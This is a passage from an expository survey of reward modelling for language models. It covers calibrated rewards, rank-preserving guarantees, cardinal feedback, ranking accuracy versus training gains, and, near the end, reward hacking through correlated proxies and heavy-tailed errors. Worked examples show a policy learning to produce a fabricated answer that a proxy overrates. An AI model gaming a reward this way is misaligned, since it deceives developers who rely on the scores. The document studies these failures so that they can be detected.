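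Replacing each score with a rank makes penalised training depend only on the order of the scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the probability that it beats a response drawn from the reference policy for the same prompt, with ties counting as half. This number keeps the order of the original scores and is the same for every strictly increasing transformation of them. In the example, all three sets of scores become 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. When there are enough possible responses that ties are negligible, the probability of a response a under best-of-n sampling is n × π(a) × C(a)^(n−1), where C(a) is the calibrated reward under the policy π being sampled.

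Penalised training on the calibrated reward gives the best trade-off between the penalty and the *win rate*, the probability that the trained model's response beats the reference policy's. For best-of-4 sampling, Balashankar and colleagues first apply an exponential function to the calibrated reward. They found that this raises the best-of-4 win rate over the strongest competing method by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summarisation. A larger language model judged the responses in these tests, and it agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

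Win rate depends only on the order of the responses, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. If developers care about more than order, the calibrated reward has the same weakness as Weng's rule of scoring rewards against a reference, because the differences between its values depend on how often the reference policy produces each response.

### Why preserving the order guarantees an improvement

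Penalised training has one guarantee that requires only that the reward put responses in the correct order. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, call a reward rank-preserving if it scores response a higher than response b whenever a is truly better. They prove that penalised training on any such reward produces a policy with a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. The theorem assumes finitely many responses, a reference policy that gives each one positive probability, and at least two responses that differ in true reward.

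Let R be the true reward, r the proxy, and w(a) = π*(a)/π_ref(a) the factor by which training changes the probability of a. By the formula for the best policy, w(a) = e^(r(a)/β)/Z, so responses with a higher r have a higher w. The expected true reward after training is the average of w(a)R(a) over responses drawn from the reference policy. Because w averages 1 over those responses, the gain from training is the covariance of w and R, which equals half the average of

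(w(a) − w(b)) × (R(a) − R(b))

over pairs a and b drawn independently from the reference policy. If a is truly better than b, both factors are positive. If a is truly worse, both are negative, and if the two tie, the product is zero. So no pair contributes a negative amount. Some pair contributes a positive amount, because two responses differ in true reward and the reference policy can produce both.

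The same theorem implies that weakening the penalty by reducing β raises the expected true reward further. This is because the best policy for a smaller β is the same as the one we would get by taking the best policy for a larger β as the new reference and training again on the same reward, with a suitable penalty. But this can fail if the scores reverse even one pair. If the scores are 0, 2.1 and 2, the expected true reward is 1.39 at β = 1 and falls towards 1 as β approaches 0, because the policy concentrates on the fair response.

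### Improving without reaching the best policy

A rank-preserving reward can still lead to a suboptimal policy. The table shows penalised training with β = 1 on the three equally likely responses. The last column is the expected true reward minus the penalty, and all numbers are rounded.

| Reward used in training | Probability of bad, fair, good | Expected true reward | KL from reference | Penalised true objective |
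|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| True reward: 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Proxy: 0, 0.1, 2 | 0.11, 0.12, 0.78 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 1.26 |
| Proxy: 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.07, 0.44, 0.49 | 1.42 | 0.21 | 1.22 |

Training on either proxy improves on the reference policy, as the theorem guarantees. Training on the first gives a higher expected true reward than training on the true reward itself, but it moves the policy so much further from the reference that the added KL penalty exceeds the gain. The second proxy barely distinguishes fair responses from good ones, so training on it leaves the fair response almost as likely as the good one. Training on the true reward always does best on the penalised objective, because any other policy π scores β × KL(π, π*) lower, where π* is the policy that maximises that objective for the true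 reward.

The penalised objective can fall below its starting value. If we multiply the true reward by 10, the trained policy gives the good response almost every time, but the objective is 0.90. Multiplying a cardinal utility by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, but here it changes the result unless we multiply β by the same number.

### Does fitting preserve the order?

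The guarantee applies only if the fitted reward is rank-preserving. Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives such a reward if most people prefer the truly better response in every pair, every pair can appear in the data, and the reward can be any function. Many other losses work too. The result assumes unlimited data, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fully extend to finite samples.

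Under these conditions, random labelling errors also leave the order unchanged. Suppose 90% of people prefer a to b, and one label in five is then flipped. The recorded share falls to 74%, which is still a majority, but the fitted gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. A pair with a true share of 60% falls to 56%, and its gap shrinks by a smaller proportion, from 0.41 to 0.24. These errors therefore change the ratios between gaps.

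With limited data, label errors can also make the learned order wrong. To reduce this effect, Nishimori and colleagues use *symmetric* losses, for which the loss on a label and the loss on its opposite add up to a constant. Random flips then don't change which reward function has the lowest expected loss. In one test, a network learned from comparisons to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of the labels flipped, it ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly with a symmetric sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the Bradley–Terry loss. With the same share of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses, an AI judge preferred responses from a model trained with the sigmoid loss to reference responses 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.5% for DPO. However, symmetric losses don't recover the sizes of reward differences.

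The assumption that the reward can be any function is harder to satisfy. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider model classes that must give some pairs of responses nearly equal scores, and argue that neural networks have this property. Suppose every function in the class scores two responses within 0.01 of each other. The lowest possible Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is then about 0.688. A function that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, which is almost minimal, but it doesn't rank the better response higher. Mohri and Zhong conclude that a nearly minimal loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

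Mohri and Zhong's proof uses a dataset that contains only one such pair, so it describes a worst case. Mistakes about near-synonyms usually matter little, but two responses that recommend 10 mg and 100 mg of a drug are also nearly the same text, and a mistake about them could matter a lot. As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong require a minimum gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, and make it larger when their meanings differ more. This helps in the drug example only if the two doses are far apart on the measure of meaning used.

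### Trade-offs between prompts

So far, all the responses have answered a single prompt. If a model could change its response to each prompt independently, training on a reward that ranks responses correctly would improve its responses to every prompt whose possible responses differ in quality. In practice, the same neural network answers every prompt, so changing its response to one can change its responses to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. Training had traded higher loss on some examples for lower loss on others.

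Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons of responses to the same prompt can't settle trade-offs between prompts. They assume that the developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A model's value is then a sum over prompts of the expected reward of its response. They show that no algorithm that uses only these comparisons can select the developer's most preferred model from every possible set of feasible models.

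The proof uses two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second to prompt 2. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and another cares more about prompt 2, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better. Their comparisons are therefore identical, so any algorithm must select the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

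In the main example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, and model B makes small improvements on two others. The medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but its improvements total 0.4, compared with 100 for model A.

Longer rankings of responses to the same prompt, such as the five-way rankings that Haldar and colleagues use, don't avoid the problem, because the two developers could also agree on those. Sun and colleagues suggest asking people to compare responses to *different* prompts, since these tend to be further apart in quality and easier to label. But this doesn't provide the missing information either, because in Whitfill and Slocum's setting, adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the ranking of models. It is therefore meaningful to ask whether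 improving a recipe is worth more than improving a poem, but not whether the recipe has a higher reward than the poem.

The theorem doesn't apply if some feasible model gives the best response to every prompt, because the rankings then identify that model. It also doesn't rule out every kind of ordinal data. We could ask the developer whether she would rather have the medical correction or both of the small improvements, and her answer would settle the choice between A and B. Her answer would still be ordinal, but it would rank combinations of responses. Whitfill and Slocum's conclusion that alignment needs cardinal feedback is therefore stronger than what they prove, though asking about enough combinations could take a lot of work.

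### What choice frequencies measure

A more direct objection to their conclusion is that the theorem treats each comparison as an error-free record of which response is better. Real annotators disagree, and how often they disagree may show how strong a preference is. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, choice frequencies determine all the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and these differences can be compared across prompts because they share a unit. Debreu's 1958 theorem derives cardinal utility from choice frequencies without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula.

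Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequencies can misrepresent importance. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and almost everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are the same, but the second improvement matters far more. Savage's example of the boy who hesitates over the pony but not between the two bicycles raised the same difficulty. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more errors when two responses are close in true score, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because it connects frequency to importance only if all differences of the same importance are equally easy to notice.

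I find this reply convincing, and the numbers in the medical example strengthen it. Under Bradley–Terry, an improvement worth 0.2 wins 55% of comparisons, one worth 20 loses about once in 500 million, and one worth 100 practically never loses. No realistic dataset could distinguish 20 from 100, since both would almost certainly win every comparison.

Their other reply is that datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. This reply is weaker, because a neural network can estimate frequencies from many similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that the network's fitted reward differences approach the true ones as the data grow, if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the true reward is a smooth enough function of the text's features. The same analysis gives poor precision when one response nearly always wins, which is the case that matters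 most here.

### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to get the better of two chatbot responses, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The instructions defined the amount as the most the labellers would happily spend, so at any higher price they would rather keep the money and take the worse response. In one example, the worse response to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message, and the recorded value of the better one was 6.34. In another, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the value was 0.13. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6–10% longer.

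The new training method, cardinal DPO, fits differences in the implied reward to these amounts by minimising the squared error. On held-out data, its error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than ordinary DPO's. This shows that a model can learn information from the amounts that ordinary comparisons don't supply. But the test favours cardinal DPO, because only cardinal DPO was trained to predict the amounts.

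Whitfill and Slocum also count it against Bradley–Terry that the distribution of the amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence because the model requires annotators' errors on a given pair to be logistic but doesn't restrict how differences in quality vary from pair to pair.

A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole model they preferred. In 90.27% of 401 cases, cardinal DPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83.29% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% for cardinal DPO and 33.33% for DPO. This test is the best evidence for the method because it measures the preference over models that the theorem concerns. The test also shows that ordinary comparisons usually led to the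 right choice.

In a simulation where a reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward. That shows the value of accurate reward differences, but it doesn't test whether people can state them. The last experiment fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on the human judgements:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
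| Preferred response chosen | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as an AI model rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

We would expect this pattern if cardinal DPO gave up small gains in style for larger gains in substance. But the differences are modest, most of the percentages are close to 50%, and Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for this experiment. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and AGIEval, which test knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other.

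The labellers said how much they would pay but never paid it. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that stated and real payments don't differ much. If everyone overstated every amount by the same factor, the ranking of models would stay the same, because all the rewards would be multiplied by the same positive number. The ranking could change if people exaggerated more for improvements that sound important, such as safety fixes.

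The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so a $5 improvement counts exactly as much as five $1 improvements. This is plausible for small sums, but less so for a medical error that could kill someone, where what a person can afford limits what she would pay. The data come from only five labellers, who agreed about 67% of the time on a separate set of shared examples. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This is harmless for one person's preferences, but with several people it determines each person's weight, as the weights in Harsanyi's theorem do.

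Willingness to pay handles the spelling mistake better than choice frequencies do, since few people would pay much to remove it. It doesn't help when labellers overlook a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, because they won't pay to correct something they haven't noticed.

For future work, Whitfill and Slocum suggest giving labellers a fixed budget or inferring values from their choices between lotteries. With a fixed budget to divide among several prompts, a labeller would have to weigh improvements on different prompts against each other.

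## Ranking accuracy and the result of training

The guarantee for rank-preserving rewards assumes that the reward model never puts two responses in the wrong order and that training reaches the best policy for the penalised objective. In practice, reward models make mistakes and developers stop training early, so developers need a way to choose among imperfect reward models. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. It is popular because it requires only preference labels, not the true reward of any response.

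*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models didn't produce better language models, and explains one way this can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

### Accurate but flat

Developers usually use policy gradient methods to train a language model on a reward model's scores. The language model writes some responses, and training makes those that score above its current average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the responses the language model is likely to write get nearly the same score, training hardly changes it.

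Reward variance measures this spread as the variance of the scores of responses drawn from the policy, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent draws. Suppose again that a model gives a bad, a fair and a good response with equal probability, and that their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A reward model that scores them 0.99, 1 and 1.01 ranks them with perfect accuracy, but its reward variance is 1/10,000 that of the true reward. Without a penalty, training on it takes 100 times as long as training on the true reward.

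Rescaling the scores would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues do put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling doesn't help if the scores differ mostly on answers the policy never writes. A reward model might score gibberish at −100 and every coherent answer close to 1. Its scores would then vary widely on a test set that contains gibberish, but hardly at all across the answers of a policy that always writes coherently.

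Their first theorem gives a minimum training time. For the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount, whether by the proxy or by the true reward, training needs a time of at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is the starting policy's average over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum tenfold. It was already known that low variance makes the objective nearly flat at the starting point. The new part of the proof shows that the slope can't quickly become steep either.

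The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy, which here has a separately adjustable number for each response. The first reward model is perfectly accurate, but training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. The second scores one good response much higher than the rest and may put the rest in the wrong order. With N possible responses, it can rank as few as N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs correctly, a share of 2/N, or 0.2% if N is 1,000. Training with it still raises the true reward by the same amount in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good response.

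A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose two responses are excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first response and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the other.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own responses and some between responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The table shows three of the first five proxies, the sixth proxy and the true reward.

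| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

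Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. I wouldn't read much into the negative correlation, because the comparison covers only a handful of rewards, including a perfectly accurate one whose variance the researchers deliberately reduced. They also note that accuracy can relate differently to the gain in other collections of reward models.

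A second experiment used four public reward models with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, a benchmark based on ranking accuracy. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between language models. The rewards from the lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for every language model and rose the most during training, but that reward model was too inaccurate for this to raise the true reward much.

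Low variance is easier to fix than a wrong order. A developer can widen the score gaps between the responses the policy writes without changing ranking accuracy. The calibrated reward of Balashankar and colleagues does this automatically by replacing each response's score with the probability that it beats a response from the reference policy. If ties are negligible, the variance of this reward under the reference policy is 1/12 on every prompt, whatever the original scores were.

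### How a middling response can stall training

Training can also be slow when the reward has plenty of variance. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study which responses gain probability during training. They consider a single prompt with finitely many responses. Each response y has a list of features φ(y), and the policy has a list of adjustable weights θ. A response's *logit* is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and its probability is proportional to e^logit. Training changes the weights continuously in the direction that raises the expected proxy reward fastest.

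Let A(z) be the *advantage* of a response z, meaning its proxy reward minus the policy's current average. The logit of y then changes at the rate

π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + the sum over other responses z of π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where π(z) is the current probability of z, ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar the features of z and y are, and ‖φ(y)‖² is the same measure for y with itself. If different responses have nothing in common and every ‖φ(y)‖² is 1, the rate is just π(y)A(y). A response that is already common therefore gains from a small advantage more than a rare one gains from a large advantage.

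Shang and colleagues use this to sort errors in the proxy by their effect on the true reward:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A poor response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because training can settle on the poor response |
| A poor response scores above the starting average but below the best one, and is more common than the best one at the start | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
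| A response other than the best one has a wrong score that is below the starting average | Benign, because it doesn't gain probability |
| A response that the starting policy almost never writes has a wrong score | Benign, because training barely notices it |
| A middling response that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial, because training doesn't stall on it |

One of their simulations makes the last row easier to believe. The best response has a true reward of 1, a middling one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The table shows how fast each response's probability changes at the start of training, first with the true reward and then with a proxy that wrongly gives the middling response −1.

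| Response | Starting probability | Change per unit of time, true reward | Change per unit of time, wrong proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | −0.004 | +0.006 |
| Middling | 0.50 | +0.13 | −0.012 |
| Three bad ones together | 0.45 | −0.13 | +0.005 |

With the true reward, the best response loses probability at first because the middling response gains so fast that it takes probability from all the others. If we follow the equation forward, the best response falls below 0.1% before it recovers, and it takes more than 10,000 units of time to become the usual response. With the wrong proxy, the best response reaches 90% after about 15 units of time.

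The wrong proxy ranks only seven of the ten pairs correctly, because it ties the middling response with the three bad ones. Its initial reward variance is also lower, at 0.19 compared with 0.82 for the true reward, so the better choice can't be identified from either ranking accuracy or initial variance. Shang and colleagues explain that the true reward's variance collapses later, when the policy writes the middling response almost every time.

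The error helps only later in training. At first, training on the wrong proxy slightly lowers the true reward, while training on the true reward raises it quickly. A developer who planned to stop early would do better to train on the true reward.

The theorem shows that the delay can be as long as we like if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the best response has starting probability p, training on the true reward takes time at least of order p^(−14/13), while training on the wrong proxy takes at most order 1/p. The guaranteed ratio of the two times grows very slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring constants, it reaches 10 only when p is about one in ten trillion. The simulation shows that the real delay can be far longer than the theorem guarantees.

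The result also depends on how similar the responses are. If the features of the middling and best responses point in opposing directions, every gain for the middling response pushes the best one down further, and the policy may never reach the best response. If the two are very similar, raising the middling response also raises the best one, and the "beneficial" error can prevent training from finding the best response.

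Partial credit raises the same issue in practice. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In the same setting, a reward of 1 for meeting both requirements and 0 otherwise taught the model both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

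### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

These results suggest counting only the misrankings that are likely to do harm. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* does not count a misranking as an error if every dispreferred response in the comparison scores below the policy's average score, which they estimate from ten sampled responses. A response that scores below this average shouldn't gain probability, whatever it is compared with. They also tried giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the policy is likely to write, but this didn't help consistently.

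They trained four language models on UltraFeedback prompts with 13 public reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward, calculated from their published scores. The last column uses accuracy on prompts from the RewardBench2 benchmark instead of the training prompts.

| Language model | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ranking accuracy on RewardBench2 |
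|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy is better than ranking accuracy for choosing a reward model for the two Llama models. Picking the reward model with the highest ranking accuracy would lose 26% of the best possible gain for the larger Llama model and 18% for the smaller one, while picking by harm-aware accuracy would select the best reward model for both. For OLMo, switching to harm-aware accuracy would raise the loss from 16% to 22%. For Qwen, the two measures are almost identical because hardly any dispreferred response scores below Qwen's average.

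Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations can still be weak or negative, and suggest two reasons. Rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward, and benchmarks often lack the prompts and responses that matter in training. The second reason fits the last column, where the benchmark would have been a poor guide for all four models.

The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of the training comparisons correctly, which put it sixth of the 13 reward models. It produced the largest gain in true reward of all 13 when used to train OLMo. But it made the smaller Llama model much worse, and an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's less than 1% of the time. No measure that ignores the policy, including ranking accuracy, could have predicted both results.

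The weak correlations may also depend on the choice of ArmoRM as the true reward. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for the smaller Llama model with a judge from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family instead. With that judge's scores, the rank correlation was 0.76 for ranking accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. However, five of the 13 reward models came from the judge's own family, and those five produced the five largest gains. Accuracy may therefore have predicted success mainly by identifying models from that family. Neither experiment measured what people prefer.

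### Agreement on average

Ranking accuracy is an average over a test set, so it can be high even if the reward model is badly wrong about something rare. Training with that reward model may then make the rare thing common. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri and colleagues make the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

In this example, the model again writes one of the three equally likely responses, except that once in 1,000 times it writes a fabricated answer that looks impressive. The fabricated answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 5. The reward model still correctly ranks 99.7% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy. The table shows the results of penalised training on this reward model for several penalty weights β. The last column is another measure of distance from the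 reference policy, explained below.

| β | Probability of the fabricated answer | Expected true reward | KL from reference | χ² from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.31 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.51 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.90 | 3.2 | 262 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 0.00 | 6.9 | 995 |

Training helps up to a point, then makes the model worse than it was before. The row about rare responses in the table of errors is consistent with this, because Shang and colleagues prove that result for a limited training time. For the error to be harmless, the response's probability must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time.

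*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking on this pattern. A designer usually chooses a proxy because it seems right for the behaviour she has in mind. In traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. The paper therefore calls a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy gives less true reward than the base policy. In the table, the correlation is 0.98, and the policies for β = 0.5 and β = 0.25 count as reward hacking.

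This avoids the main problem with hackability, which is that nearly every proxy counts as hackable, because a proxy can be correlated and still be very wrong about things the base policy rarely does. But if the base policy is poor, a proxy can lead to quite bad results without counting as hacked.

The correlation also gives a guarantee if the new policy stays close to the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a leftover error, which has standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the true reward. Let w be the factor by which the new policy changes the share of visits to a state and action, and let χ² be the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average leftover error can rise by at most √χ². So

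gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

In the example, the bound is nearly exact. For β = 1, it guarantees a gain of 0.49, and the actual gain is 0.51. For β = 0.5, it allows a loss of about 0.10, and the actual loss is about the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a result of this kind to argue that developers should penalise χ² instead of KL, and should apply the penalty to the states and actions that a policy visits, not just its choices in each state. In the table, χ² rises about 140-fold between β = 1 and β = 0.5, where the policy goes wrong, while KL rises only ninefold. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, applying the penalty to visited states and actions led to better true performance in every setting, and the standard penalty was hard to tune in some.

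Calculating the bound requires r and the true reward's standard deviation under the base policy, which a developer can estimate only if she can measure the true reward on a sample. Without these estimates, a positive correlation guarantees only that the first small step of training on a prompt raises the expected true reward, because the initial rate of increase under penalised training is proportional to the covariance of the two rewards. After that step, the policy produces different responses, and the correlation may no longer be positive.

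### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and ask what happens if some errors are extremely large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

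Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Proxy rewards above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. If a trained policy instead produces them once in 10,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before, its expected proxy reward rises by about 150, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.003. Its responses are the same as before 99.99% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes unless true rewards can also be enormous. The KL penalty therefore doesn't stop the policy from raising its proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward. A χ² penalty would, because the policy's χ² divergence from the base policy is about ten billion.

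By contrast, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues don't think heavy tails make disaster certain, because the policies in their theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies and training may find others. The problem also can't occur if rewards are bounded. In 2024 they examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for so large a divergence. They warn that future reward models may behave differently.

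Ranking accuracy can't show whether scores are heavy-tailed, because a strictly increasing transformation can make heavy-tailed scores light-tailed or bounded without changing any comparison. Bounding the scores removes the easy way to get an enormous proxy reward, but a different way of optimising shows that it doesn't necessarily make the high scores meaningful.

Suppose we keep only the responses that score above some threshold. If the true reward and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a response with a score of 10 has an expected true reward of 5, so the expected true reward of the kept responses keeps rising with the threshold. But if the error's tail is heavy enough and much heavier than the true reward's, Kwa and colleagues prove that this expected true reward falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. Almost all of the highest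 scores are then due to huge errors.

The order of the scores alone determines which responses pass the threshold, so bounding the scores doesn't help if we transform the threshold the same way. If the proxy preserved the true order, raising the threshold could never lower the average true reward of the kept responses, but with one misranked response it can. In the example with the fabricated answer, keeping only responses that score above 2, instead of at least 2, lowers the average true reward from 1.99 to 0.

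### What the tests can certify

The table compares the tests by the most that a good result can establish.

| Test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking of all possible responses to a prompt | Best-of-n keeps a truly best candidate, and the best penalised policy beats the reference policy | How long training takes, and trade-offs between prompts |
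| High ranking accuracy on a benchmark | Mistakes are rare on responses like those in the benchmark | Responses that the policy writes, now or later in training |
| High reward variance | The objective isn't flat at the start | Whether higher scores are truly better, and whether training stalls later |
| High harm-aware accuracy | Few dispreferred test responses score above both the preferred one and the policy's average | Harmful errors outside the test, and changes in the policy's average during training |
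| Positive correlation under the base policy | A small enough first step improves the true reward | How far training can go, unless we also know r and limit χ² |
| Light-tailed scores in a sample | No sign of cheap, enormous scores | Rare errors that the sample missed, like the fabricated answer |

Only the condition in the first row guarantees anything about the result of penalised training, and no finite set of comparisons can verify that condition for responses nobody has compared. The other tests take less work, but a developer who relies on them still has to check the trained model itself.
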